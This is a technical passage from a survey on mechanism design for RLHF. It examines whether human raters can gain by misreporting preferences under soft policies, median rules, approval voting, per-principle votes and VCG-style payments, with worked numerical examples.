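If a single report barely affects the policy, a rater gains almost nothing by reporting honestly rather than falsely. Pai and Roth note the drawback that every report is then approximately optimal, including a random one. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) adds that even a slight concern about revealing one's views could outweigh the benefit of honesty. A rater embarrassed by their true preference might therefore hide it.

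Pai and Roth point out that the problem is less serious if a report also affects something only the person reporting receives. For example, a rater's answers could determine the settings of their own assistant as well as contributing to the shared reward model. A careless rater would then get an assistant that suited them less well. Payments, which *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) proposes, can also make honesty strictly better for the rater. A later section discusses them.

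Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, make honesty exactly optimal without payments in some settings. They do this by usually running the exponential mechanism but occasionally running another procedure, in which a liar loses more than they could gain by lying in the exponential mechanism.

This works poorly for one shared model. Random dictatorship could serve as the occasional procedure, but it penalises a false report only when it draws that rater, so in a pool of 1,000 the expected penalty is a thousandth of the full one. In the example with 1,000 raters, a rater who makes the swap gains 0.0013 under the soft policy and loses 0.0001 under random dictatorship. To remove the gain, the developer would have to use random dictatorship for about 93% of the answers.

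### Approximating any voting rule

A developer may want to keep a particular voting rule and soften it only as much as necessary. *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) shows how to do this for any deterministic rule. Each option is scored by the minimum number of reports that would have to change for the rule to select it. The winner scores 0, and an option that would win only if at least 20 raters changed their reports scores 20. One false report can change each score by at most 1.

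The softened rule selects an option that needs d changes with probability proportional to exp(−ξd), where ξ = ½·ln(1 + ε). Here ξ plays the role of β and Δ is 1, so exp(2βΔ) − 1 equals ε exactly. The probability of selecting an option that needs more than δ changes is at most

(m − 1) / ((1 + ε)^((δ+1)/2) + m − 1).

With three options and 100 million voters, Birrell and Pass set ε to 0.005. If changing 5,000 votes couldn't change the winner, the softened rule selects that winner with a probability of at least 99.999%. The formula doesn't include the number of voters, so this also holds for 100,000 raters, where 5,000 changes are 5% of the pool. With 100 raters, the guarantee is very weak. Even if it would take 50 changed reports to alter the result, the formula allows a 64% chance of a wrong selection, compared with 67% for an equal draw.

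Birrell and Pass also give a linear version that never selects an option that would need too many changes to win. They argue that people usually won't bother with a lie that gains so little, because lying is uncomfortable and finding a lie that helps takes effort.

They also state a lower limit that cannot be true as stated, namely that if ε is below 1/(n·m³), the only ε-strategyproof rules are mixtures of rules that depend on one rater and rules that can select only two options. A counterexample is the rule that uses random dictatorship with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise selects the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, draws an option with equal probabilities. No lie helps under random dictatorship, and the other part is used with probability ε, so no rater can gain more than ε. But this rule isn't such a mixture. It always selects a unanimous favourite, so it can't include rules limited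 to two options. It also can't consist only of one-rater rules, because the effect of one rater's report on the Condorcet part depends on the others' reports. The proof doesn't exclude such rules because it considers only raters with equally spaced utilities, while the theorem by Gibbard on which it relies requires strategyproofness for all utility functions.

Mixtures like this one may suit a small panel better than a soft policy does. In the running example, Rater 1 gains 0.267 from the swap under the Condorcet part and loses 0.033 under random dictatorship. The swap therefore benefits Rater 1 on average only if the developer uses the Condorcet part more than one time in nine.

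### How far one label moves a fitted reward

Δ is easy to calculate when the reward is an average over raters. But a trained reward model uses each label to estimate scores for many responses, so one label can have a larger or smaller effect.

Zhang and colleagues derive a limit for reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of d fixed features. For one changed label it is

κ = β·(2 + 2·exp(2b)) / λ,

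where b is the greatest length the vector of weights may have, and λ measures how much data the comparisons provide about the combination of features they cover least. If N comparisons cover all the features evenly, λ can be about N/d. With 15 features, 100,000 comparisons, β = 1 and b = 1, one label gives κ = 0.0025. A rater who supplies 100 labels can change them all, which raises κ to 0.25 and the limit on their gain to 0.29.

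The limit depends heavily on b. With b = 5, which allows much larger differences between scores, κ for a single label is 6.6, so a developer couldn't use the formula to promise raters anything. The true effect of a label may be far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case. The limit is also weaker if some topic has few comparisons, because λ depends on the least covered features.

Training also doesn't produce the exact policy in the formula. Zhang and colleagues show that if every probability is within a factor of exp(c) of its ideal value, κ grows by at most 2c. To keep a guarantee of 0.0025 from doubling, the trained policy would have to match every response's ideal probability to within about 0.1%. The theorem doesn't cover reward models that learn their own features, as large language models do.

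### Lies that help whatever the rater's utilities

Whatever the size of the pool, a soft policy may also be weakly strategyproof, so that no lie helps a rater under every utility function that fits their ranking. Brandt and Lederer prove that all score-based rules have this property when rankings have no ties. Such a rule gives each option a score of zero or more, and selects it with probability proportional to that score. When a rater moves B above a neighbouring A, three conditions must hold:

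- The scores of all other options stay the same.
- B's score doesn't fall.
- If B's score stays the same, so does A's.

(Brandt and Lederer also allow one option to have an infinite score, in which case the rule always selects it.) Gibbard's theorem places a similar condition on the probabilities, but here only the scores must stay the same. C's probability can change because the total of all scores changes.

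The proof compares the total score before and after a lie. If the total rises, the rater's favourite loses probability, since no lie can raise its score, and a rater who cares only about the favourite is worse off. If the total falls, the rater's worst option gains probability, since no lie can lower its score, and a rater who mainly wants to avoid that option is worse off. If the total stays the same, the best option in the rater's true ranking whose score changed must have a lower score, so the rater has a smaller chance of getting that option or something better. In each case, the lie lowers the rater's expected utility under some utility function that fits the true ranking.

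A policy proportional to π_base(y)·exp(β·Borda(y)) meets the conditions if the base model gives every response some probability. Swapping A and B in one ranking moves a point from one to the other and leaves the other responses' totals unchanged. A policy proportional to π_base(y)·exp(β·Copeland(y)) also meets the conditions. The swap can affect only the majority contest between A and B, so it changes both of their Copeland scores or neither.

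A Bradley–Terry model's fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda scores, but they don't meet the first condition. Halpern and colleagues show that in the best fit, each response's expected win rate equals its observed overall win rate, and each expected win rate depends on all the scores. When A's score changes, the scores of C and D must adjust to keep their win rates the same.

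This can make a lie profitable under every utility function. Suppose 1,000 raters rank four responses, and the fitted scores are 1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. A rater with the true ranking DABC reports DBAC. The new fit, calculated from the win-rate condition at β = 1, changes as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | −0.0019 | +0.0019 | −0.0005 | +0.0005 |
| Policy before the lie | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
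| Change in percentage points | −0.009 | +0.009 | −0.022 | +0.022 |

C's score is close to A's, so contests between the two are informative and C's score falls with A's. D's score rises with B's for the same reason. The rater's favourite, D, becomes more likely, the worst response, C, becomes less likely, and A's small loss in probability is less than D's gain. The rater therefore has a higher chance of getting D, of getting D or A, and of getting anything but C. The policy isn't weakly strategyproof, although the same policy with true Borda scores would be.

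### Burying a response behind one that never appears

Even where weak strategyproofness holds, it can do very little to limit the gain from a false report. Suppose the running example also includes a response D that all three raters rank last and that the base model writes once in a million attempts. D might come from an older model that supplied some of the comparison data. If Rater 1 reports ABDC instead of ABCD, C loses a point and D gains one. A and B keep their scores, but at β = 1 the probability of each rises from 33% to 37%. Rater 1's expected utility rises from 0.633 to 0.699, whereas swapping A and B would raise it by only 0.0005. At β = 3, reporting ABDC raises it to 0.802.

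The rule remains weakly strategyproof because D's probability also rises, from about one in seven million to one in five million. A rater who considered A, B and C almost exactly equal and D far worse would lose by telling this lie, but practically everyone else would gain. Developers can prevent this manipulation by asking raters to rank only responses that the policy might actually produce.

### Efficiency and ties

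Soft policies give some probability to a response y even when every rater prefers another response x. In that case, x's average Borda total is at least 1 higher than y's. If the base model produces both equally often, the policy then produces y at most exp(−β) times as often as x, which is 37% as often at β = 1 and 5% at β = 3.

A developer might hope to remove such responses and keep weak strategyproofness. Brandt and Lederer prove that this is impossible with five or more options if the rule treats all options alike and uses only majority margins, the information that pooled pairwise labels provide. One step of their proof uses these reports:

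| Rater | Honest report | Changed report |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | ABECD | ABECD |
| Rater 2 | BCEAD | BCAED |
| Rater 3 | ECABD | ECABD |

They show that a rule with all the required properties would have to choose with equal probability among A, B and E after the honest reports, and among A, B and C after the changed ones. Rater 2 prefers C to E, so the lie helps them under every utility function that fits their ranking.

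Efficient rules do exist if the developer asks raters for their favourites. The developer can score each response by counting how many raters rank it first and raising that count to a power. A response that nobody ranks first scores zero, so the rule never selects a dominated response. A high power makes the most popular favourite almost certain to win. Brandt and Lederer suspect that no weakly strategyproof rule is both ex post efficient and certain to select a Condorcet winner. They have proved this for rules based on majority margins and for rules that draw equally among the options they select, but the general case is open.

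Fewer rules are possible when developers let raters mark two responses as equally good. For this case, Brandl and colleagues proved in 2018 that with at least four raters and four options, no weakly strategyproof rule that treats all raters alike and all options alike can be ex ante efficient. Ex ante efficiency means that no other lottery is at least as good for every rater and better for some, under all utilities that fit their rankings. A rule can still be ex post efficient, as random serial dictatorship is. The result goes further than the 2015 theorem described earlier, which covered only extensions of random dictatorship. The original proof used 47 sets of reports and was checked by computer. Brandt and Lederer reduced it to 13 sets and less than two pages.

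### Raters who know what they want

A lie counts as harmless under weak strategyproofness if it would hurt somebody with the same ranking. But a rater knows their own utilities, at least roughly, and doesn't care whether others with that ranking would gain from the lie. Rater 1, for example, gains by lying if the developer cubes the Borda scores, as an earlier section showed, even though that rule is weakly strategyproof.

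The weak standard is more useful against people who advise raters. For a given set of reports, nobody could publish a lie that benefits every rater with the ranking ABC, because some of them would lose by following it. The standard also protects against raters who know their ranking but are unsure how strongly they feel, and who will lie only if they can't lose by lying.

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, instead requires that no rater whose utility function belongs to a set specified by the developer can gain by lying. Two of the paper's rules modify random dictatorship. In the conditions below, a rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at v and their worst option at 0.

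The first rule selects an option if all but at most k raters rank it first, and otherwise draws a rater at random. It protects exactly those raters for whom v is at most 1/(k + 1), so the second choice may be worth up to half as much as the favourite when k = 1, but only up to a tenth as much when k = 9. The second rule selects an option if more than half of the raters rank it first, and otherwise draws with equal probability from the options that at least one rater ranks first. It protects raters who value their second choice no more than an equal draw among all the options. Neither rule protects Rater 1, who values B at 0.9 and such a draw at 0.633.

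Rules that always select a Condorcet winner when one exists give less protection against manipulation. With three options, suppose the rule selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws from all three with equal probability. Only raters who value their second choice at exactly 0.5 then never gain by misreporting. A rater who values it more may gain by creating a Condorcet winner, as Rater 1 does, and one who values it less may gain by creating a cycle. Lederer proves that with four or more options, no rule that always selects a Condorcet winner can prevent such gains for even a single pattern of utilities across every ranking.

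Soft policies don't protect a useful set of raters either. In the running example at β = 3, the swap benefits only raters who value B above 0.73. But if A makes up 0.1% of the policy's answers and B and C about half each, the same swap benefits even a rater who values B at only 0.1. That rater loses almost nothing by giving up a favourite that almost never appears, and only the size of the pool keeps the gain from the swap small.

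Lederer's last theorem concerns raters like Rater 1, who value their two best responses almost equally. Suppose a rule is ex post efficient and protects raters whose gap between first and second choice is at most ε/2 times the gap between second and third. If ℓ of the n raters rank a response first, the rule cannot guarantee it a probability above ℓ/n + ε. Rater 1's gaps are 0.1 and 0.9, which gives an ε of 0.22. An efficient rule that protects such raters can therefore guarantee a probability of at most 72% to a response that half of all raters rank first, compared with 50% under random dictatorship. If Rater 1 valued B at 0.99, the limit would be 52%.

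## Restricting what raters can report: medians, approvals and yes-or-no questions

### The median on a line

Suppose three raters disagree only about how long an answer should be. They want 50, 100 and 400 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the developer aims for the average of the three requests, 183 words, the third rater can get exactly 400 by asking for 1,050. If the developer aims for the median, 100 words, asking for 1,050 has no effect, because 100 is still the middle request. The third rater can move the median only by asking for fewer than 100 words, which makes the answer even shorter. Similarly, the first rater can move it only by asking for more than 100 words, which makes the answer even longer. The second rater already has what they want.

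The median is also the Condorcet winner, since majorities prefer it to anything longer or shorter. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) covers rules in which raters with single-peaked preferences report only their ideal point. If such a rule is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient, it must take the median of the raters' reports and some fixed points that the developer adds, one fewer than the number of raters, so it needs no lottery. With three raters, adding one point at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, while adding two points at zero selects the shortest request. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects these added points, known as phantom voters, to winning coalitions like those in the two-option rules described earlier.

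The theorems for three or more options assume that raters may hold any ranking, so they don't apply here. If three responses lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the running example each response is somebody's last choice, so those raters' preferences aren't single-peaked on any line. In the previous section on maximal lotteries, a rater created a cycle by reporting ACB. If the responses lie in the order A, B, C, a developer could reject that report as impossible because it ranks B last.

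But rejecting reports doesn't change what raters want. Suppose a rater likes 50 words best, 400 second best and anything in between least, and the other two raters ask for 150 and 400. If this rater honestly asks for 50, the median is 150, but asking for 400 raises it to 400, which the rater prefers. A form that accepts only one number would hide such preferences, but raters who have them could still gain by misreporting.

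Single-peakedness is plausible for qualities that a developer could adjust along a single scale, such as length, formality or the number of warnings. Training is also simple, since the reward can fall with a response's distance from the median. But training must bring responses to the median. If the base model is wordy and training shifts it only weakly, answers will be longer than the median, and a rater who wants 100 words may ask for 60 to compensate.

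A developer with several dials can take a separate median for each. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) studies raters who judge an outcome by its straight-line distance from their ideal point, when any point in the space is available. Taking medians along fixed perpendicular axes is strategyproof for these raters. Their total distance from the result is at most about 1.55 times the smallest possible, however many dimensions there are. With three or more raters, no other deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a better worst case. Random dictatorship can reach almost twice the minimum, as in the earlier example with one distant rater. The axes must not depend on the reports, so a developer who learns them from the raters' own data may lose the guarantee.

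### When raters report reward functions

Raters in RLHF compare responses rather than name an ideal point, and the developer infers what they value from these comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this case, assuming that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response. A rater lies by labelling as if their weights were different.

They first show that two existing methods for raters with different preferences are open to manipulation. Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the policy with the highest total reward over all raters, using cautious estimates. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off rater. Suppose response X scores 0.5 on each of two features, and response Y scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One rater cares only about the first feature, so their true weights are (1, 0), but they consider reporting (1, −1), as if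 they disliked the second. The other rater's weights are (0, 1) in the Pessimistic Social Welfare example and (0.5, 0.5) in the MaxMin-RLHF example.

| Method | First rater's report | Score of X | Score of Y | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Social Welfare | Honest | 1 | 0.75 | X |
| Pessimistic Social Welfare | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | Y |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Honest | 0.5 | 0.375 | X |
| MaxMin-RLHF | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.375 | Y |

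Each time, the lie raises the first rater's true utility from 0.5 to 0.75. If MaxMin-RLHF can randomize between the two responses, it produces Y 57% of the time after the lie, and the rater still gains 0.14.

One rater can also ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose X is worth almost 1 in total to the other raters and nothing to Rater 1. Y has 0.01 of a feature Rater 1 likes and a large amount of a second feature that nobody cares about. If Rater 1 claims to care only about the second feature, and as strongly as the method allows, Pessimistic Social Welfare selects Y. Rater 1 gains 0.01, while total welfare falls from almost 1 to 0.01. The example depends on the other raters having weak preferences, since together they care about X only as much as one rater may claim to care about anything. Scaling every rater's weights to the same length would prevent this particular attack in a large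 pool, but would also discard real differences in how much people care.

Raters can also gain by exaggerating in standard training. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider systems that choose between two given options, with raters whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with stronger preferences picks the option they prefer more consistently, so raters can overstate their preferences by labelling more consistently than they honestly would. In this setting a stronger report is always better for the rater, so there is no best report.

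### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, the worst-case welfare of any strategyproof method is at most 1/k of the best possible.

For policies that don't randomise, the proof turns the method into an election. Each response has its own feature, so raters can have any ranking. A rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. If the method achieved more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare, at least three responses could win, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the method would have to be a dictatorship. Suppose the dictator's second choice is everybody else's favourite, and the others consider the dictator's favourite worthless. The dictatorship then achieves a total welfare of 1, while the dictator's second choice would give almost k.

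For randomised policies, the preprint uses the example in which all raters have different favourites and the same second choice. It treats every strategyproof lottery rule as a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. Gibbard's 1977 theorem is weaker, because it allows any unilateral rule in place of a dictatorship. For instance, a developer could draw a rater and toss a coin between that rater's first and second choices. This rule is strategyproof, and in the example it selects the shared second choice half the time, so it achieves more than half of the best welfare. The preprint's argument also assigns only one utility function to each ranking, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires that no rater gains by misreporting under any utility function that fits their ranking.

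A different example restores the limit for rules that use only rankings. Suppose each rater has t − 1 favourites that nobody else likes, ranks the same shared response in place t, and values these t responses at almost 1 and all others at almost 0. We need only consider rules that treat all raters and all responses alike, because a developer could shuffle the names before applying any other rule without making its worst case worse. By Barberà's classification, such a rule is a mixture of a point-voting rule and a supporting-size rule. A point-voting rule selects the shared response with probability at most 1/t, since no place in the ranking can have a better chance than the places above it. A supporting-size rule selects it with probability at most 2/m, which is no higher than 1/t when there are at least three raters. Any other response has a total value of about 1, so the rule achieves at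 most about 1/k + 1/t of the best welfare. This limit is 11% with ten raters and t = 100, which takes 991 responses, and it approaches 1/k as the number of responses grows.

Hylland's theorem gives the same limit for rules that also use reported intensities, if they always select a unanimous favourite, because the only such rules that resist manipulation are random dictatorships. Neither argument covers intensity-based rules that sometimes fail to select a unanimous favourite.

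The limit therefore applies to long lists of responses. With three responses and no negative utilities, choosing one at random with equal probability guarantees, on average, at least a third of the best possible welfare, even with 1,000 raters. With very many responses, random dictatorship achieves 1/k of the best possible welfare, the most a ranking-based rule can guarantee.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

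Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by restricting which combinations of features a policy can produce. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons separately. This gives the rater's maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that make their choices most probable.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that is very likely to contain the weights the rater reported. It shrinks as the rater supplies more comparisons.
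3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Doing this for all possible picks gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The restriction is that the average features a policy can produce form a box, or hyperrectangle, so the developer can set each feature anywhere between its minimum and maximum without affecting the others. If the weights are known exactly, the best policy maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative, regardless of the median's size. With an odd number of raters, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature between "more" and "less". A false vote can only help the option the rater likes less, so the method is exactly strategyproof.

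With a limited number of comparisons, it is only approximately so. If each rater supplies N comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ a rater gains at most

constant · κ · √((d + log(k/δ))/N)

by misreporting. Here κ measures how badly the rater's comparisons cover the features that any policy might use. The rater can't influence κ, because it depends on the responses they compare and not on their answers. A small gain remains possible because estimation errors can give a weight near zero the wrong sign. A rater may exaggerate to prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that exaggeration that keeps the right signs doesn't weaken their welfare guarantee.

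The bound is too loose for small datasets. With 15 features and 57 comparisons per rater, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' data on language-model responses, the square root alone is above 0.5. The constant also includes a factor of about 5 if rewards can range from −1 to 1, and about 150 if they can range from −5 to 5.

When raters are honest, the policy's average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

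constant · √(d·log(k/δ)/k) + constant · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ))/N),

where κ* measures how badly the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. The second term comes from estimating the weights. To keep it the same with ten times as many raters, each rater must supply about 100 times as many comparisons. The proof adds up the errors of all the raters, so the actual loss may be smaller, but the factor k remains in the bound even when all raters agree. Similar bounds hold for tasks with several steps, such as a long conversation.

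The first term measures the gap between the median weight and the average weight. As the number of raters grows, the median approaches the average only if the two coincide in the population, as they do when weights are spread symmetrically. The preprint derives a shrinking gap from the assumption that raters' weights come independently from a distribution in which extreme values are rare, which isn't enough. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3, and the policy can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The average weight is 0.6, so the best setting is 1, with an average utility of 0.6. The median weight is −1, so the method sets the feature to −1, and average utility is −0.6 however many raters there are.

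The median can also leave out what small groups care about. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) points out that a feature-by-feature median can lie outside the set of weighted averages of the reports. If three raters each care about a different feature, with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others, the median weight is 0 for all three features. The policy then gets no reward for providing any of them, even when it could provide all three and satisfy everyone. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the reports, gives each feature a weight of 1/3, but it is less resistant to misreporting.

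### Why the box matters

The running example shows what happens without a box. We assume that each response has its own feature, so a rater's weights are their utilities for A, B and C, and that Raters 2 and 3 also value the three responses at 1, 0.9 and 0 in order of preference.

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rater 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
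| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Median if Rater 1 reports 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Honest reports lead to a tie, worth 0.633 to Rater 1 if the developer picks one of the three responses at random. The false report, which again ranks B above A, makes B the only winner and is worth 0.9. The policy can't raise the probabilities of A, B and C independently, because they must sum to 1. The same conflict between features produces the limit of 1/k.

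The features of real responses rarely vary independently, as a box requires. A longer answer usually contains more detail and more warnings, and an answer that leaves out every risk may also be less useful. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the feature averages that a system can achieve when each choice is between two given options. These averages form a zonotope, which is a box along the feature axes only if the two options in every choice differ in a single feature. A developer could approximate a box by giving a model separate controls for length, tone and similar qualities, and checking that changing one doesn't affect the others.

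The assumption of linear rewards seems less of a problem. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features to their linear functions, the share of people's other choices between language-model responses that the functions predicted correctly rose only from 74.5% to 77.3%, and the predicted probabilities became less accurate overall. The preprint reports no experiments with the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, so it doesn't test how the method performs when the features don't form a box.

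### Good-or-bad labels

A thumbs-up button collects less information than a ranking. Suppose raters' true preferences have only two grades, so that each rater values every good response at 1 and every bad one at 0. Under approval voting, each rater marks the responses they consider good, and the developer selects the one with the most marks, choosing among tied responses at random with equal probability. Raters cannot improve their chance of getting a good response by misreporting, because withholding a mark from a good response can only hurt its chances and marking a bad one can only help it win. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong found in 2005 that this rule is strategyproof, efficient and anonymous for such preferences. It also maximises total welfare, because the number of marks a response receives equals the number of raters who value it at 1.

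The softer policies used in RLHF become strategyproof too. Let a response's reward be the share of raters who approve of it, with the usual policy

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(β·share(y)).

A rater's expected utility is the total probability of the responses they consider good. Marking a good response as good raises its weight, and refusing to mark a bad one keeps its weight as low as possible, so honest labels can only increase the rater's chance of getting a good response. This holds for any tilt strength and any base model, as long as a label on one response affects only that response's reward. A neural reward model that generalises from one response to others violates this condition.

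Approval voting can still shut out a minority, since it always selects X if 51% of raters approve only of X and 49% only of Y. Bogomolnaia and colleagues conjectured that no strategyproof and ex ante efficient rule gives every rater some chance of a response they approve of. The soft policy gives every rater that chance, but it wastes probability on responses nobody approves of.

The guarantee disappears with a third grade. Rater 1, who values B at 0.9, must decide whether to approve of it as well as A. Suppose Rater 2 approves only of B:

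| Rater 3 approves of | Rater 1 approves of A and B | Rater 1 approves of A only |
|---|---|---|
| C | B wins, worth 0.9 | Three-way tie, worth 0.633 |
| C and A | A and B tie, worth 0.95 | A wins, worth 1 |

Rater 1's best answer depends on what Rater 3 does. If the instructions define "good" as anything worth more than 0.5, Rater 1 would honestly approve of both A and B. In the second case, however, Rater 1 gains 0.05 by withholding approval from B.

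Two grades may describe preferences well when a response either meets a requirement or doesn't, such as not revealing a password, but they describe preferences about style badly. Even labels for harm, which seem to suit a yes-or-no question, can be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that many recorded labels aren't settled judgements of good and bad, though it doesn't show whether the remaining raters see two grades or several.

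### Separate votes on principles

A developer may also ask raters which principles the model should follow, instead of asking about individual responses. Ten proposed principles, each adopted or rejected, give 1,024 possible sets. If raters could rank these sets in any order, the impossibility theorems would apply. They don't apply if preferences are separable, meaning that whether a rater wants a principle doesn't depend on which others the developer adopts.

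With separable preferences, a majority vote on each principle is strategyproof, because a rater's vote affects only that principle and a false vote can only push the result in the direction the rater dislikes. Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if every set of principles can win, the only deterministic strategyproof rules are those that decide each principle separately, by whether its supporters form a winning coalition. The developer may set different thresholds for different principles, such as two thirds for one that restricts users. To give minorities some influence, the developer could also let a randomly drawn rater decide each principle, which remains strategyproof.

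Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the same idea to systems that choose between two given options, treating every choice the system will face as a separate issue. Any rule that decides each issue from the options raters prefer is strategyproof if additional support never hurts an option, and it doesn't require a box. But the developer must know how each rater would decide every case, or predict it from honest reports.

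Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, notes that separate votes generally aren't efficient. Suppose three raters vote on three principles, and each rater would lose 3 if a different principle passed but gain 1 from each of the other two. If they vote honestly, every principle passes by two votes to one, and each rater ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. All three raters would be better off if none passed, and they could agree to vote against every principle. No rater would gain by breaking that agreement alone, but any two would gain by both voting honestly, because the principle that only the third rater opposes would then pass.

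Separability is also a demanding assumption. The Stanford chapter gives the example of helpfulness and harmlessness, since a very helpful answer may carry some risk. Suppose a rater wants the model to give detailed medical advice, but only if it also tells users when to see a doctor. The rater values both principles together at 1, neither at 0.5, and detailed advice alone at 0. If the principle about seeing a doctor is going to fail and the rater's vote decides the one about detailed advice, voting honestly for detailed advice gives them 0 and voting against it gives them 0.5.

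The way a developer uses the principles can create such dependence even when raters would judge each one on its own. Constitutional AI draws one principle at random to guide each comparison, so adding a principle means the judge uses the others less often. A rater who cares mainly about honesty may therefore vote against a principle about politeness that they mildly support. Separate votes are easier to defend when the judge applies each principle only to its own kind of request, such as one to medical questions and another to fiction.

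## Payments, track records and peer prediction

The proposals so far change how reports determine the outcome. A developer can instead change what raters gain or lose from their reports by paying them, charging them, or giving them more or less influence later.

### Charging raters for their effect on others

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each rater states how much money each response is worth to them, and the developer selects the response with the highest total. Each rater then pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes the other raters.

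In the running example, suppose each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their third at 0. Each response is then worth 1.9 in total, and the developer draws one of the three with equal probability. Without Rater 1, the developer would select C, which is worth 1.9 to the other two raters.

| Rater 1's report for A, B, C | Selected | Worth to Rater 1 | Worth to the others | Rater 1's charge | Rater 1's net gain |
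|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 (honest) | Equal draw | 0.633 | 1.267 | 0.633 | 0 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The charge cancels everything Rater 1 gains by lying. If B were worth only 0.8 to them, the same lie would leave them 0.1 worse off than telling the truth.

Honesty is always optimal for a rater under this mechanism. A rater's net gain is the value of the selected response to everyone, including the rater, minus the value the others would have received if the rater had not taken part. The rater can't influence the second amount, so they want the developer to maximise total value, which the developer does if the rater reports honestly.

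The impossibility theorems don't apply because they assume that raters may rank outcomes in any order, whereas here an outcome includes a payment and everybody prefers to pay less. The mechanism can also produce a compromise. In the earlier example of ten raters with a shared second choice, S, the developer selects S because it is worth 9 to the raters in total, while each favourite is worth 1. Nobody pays, because S would still win if any one rater were left out.

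But the mechanism gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more. People with several accounts can also manipulate it. If someone claims through two accounts that B is worth 10, B would still win if either account were removed, so neither account pays anything. Raters must also put a price on every response. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) replaces these prices with comparisons in resource allocation problems.

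### Fine-tuning one model for several groups

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups that share the cost of one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that gives every response a value of zero or more. Either the largest value must be 1 or the values must add up to 1. The provider trains the policy to maximize the total value to members of all groups, minus a penalty for distance from the base model.

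Without charges, a group can almost always gain by lying, unless it values all responses equally. If it gives its least preferred response a positive value, it can gain by reporting a lower value for that response, whatever the other groups report. If that value is already zero, the group can usually gain by changing the values it reports for other responses. Sun and colleagues give a condition under which such a lie exists and argue that the condition is very likely to hold.

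To calculate a group's charge, the provider also trains a model without that group. The charge is the others' total value minus the penalty under that model, less the same quantity under the final model. In the running example, with each rater as a group of one and a tilt strength of 1, Rater 1 can exaggerate the value of B:

| Rater 1's report for A, B, C | Policy | Worth to Rater 1 | Charge | Net gain |
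|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 (honest) | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.633 | 0.108 | 0.525 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 32.2%, 35.6%, 32.2% | 0.642 | 0.118 | 0.524 |

The guarantee assumes that a favourite response is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If every response were worth twice as much money to Rater 1, but the form still capped reported values at 1, Rater 1 would gain 0.018 from the exaggeration and pay an extra 0.010.

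Under the usual penalty, any other charges that make honesty optimal differ from these only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. A developer could therefore pay each group a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it. The method doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which serves the worst-off rater, because its objective isn't a sum over groups. If the provider's copy of each reward model is off by at most ε for any response, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

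The main practical obstacle is that n groups require n extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the provider either use saved checkpoints from the main run or stop the extra runs early. Using checkpoints requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee, because a group's report influences those checkpoints. Stopping early keeps honesty optimal but may result in negative charges. Either might work for five hospitals, but early-stopped runs for thousands of individual raters would still take far too much compute.

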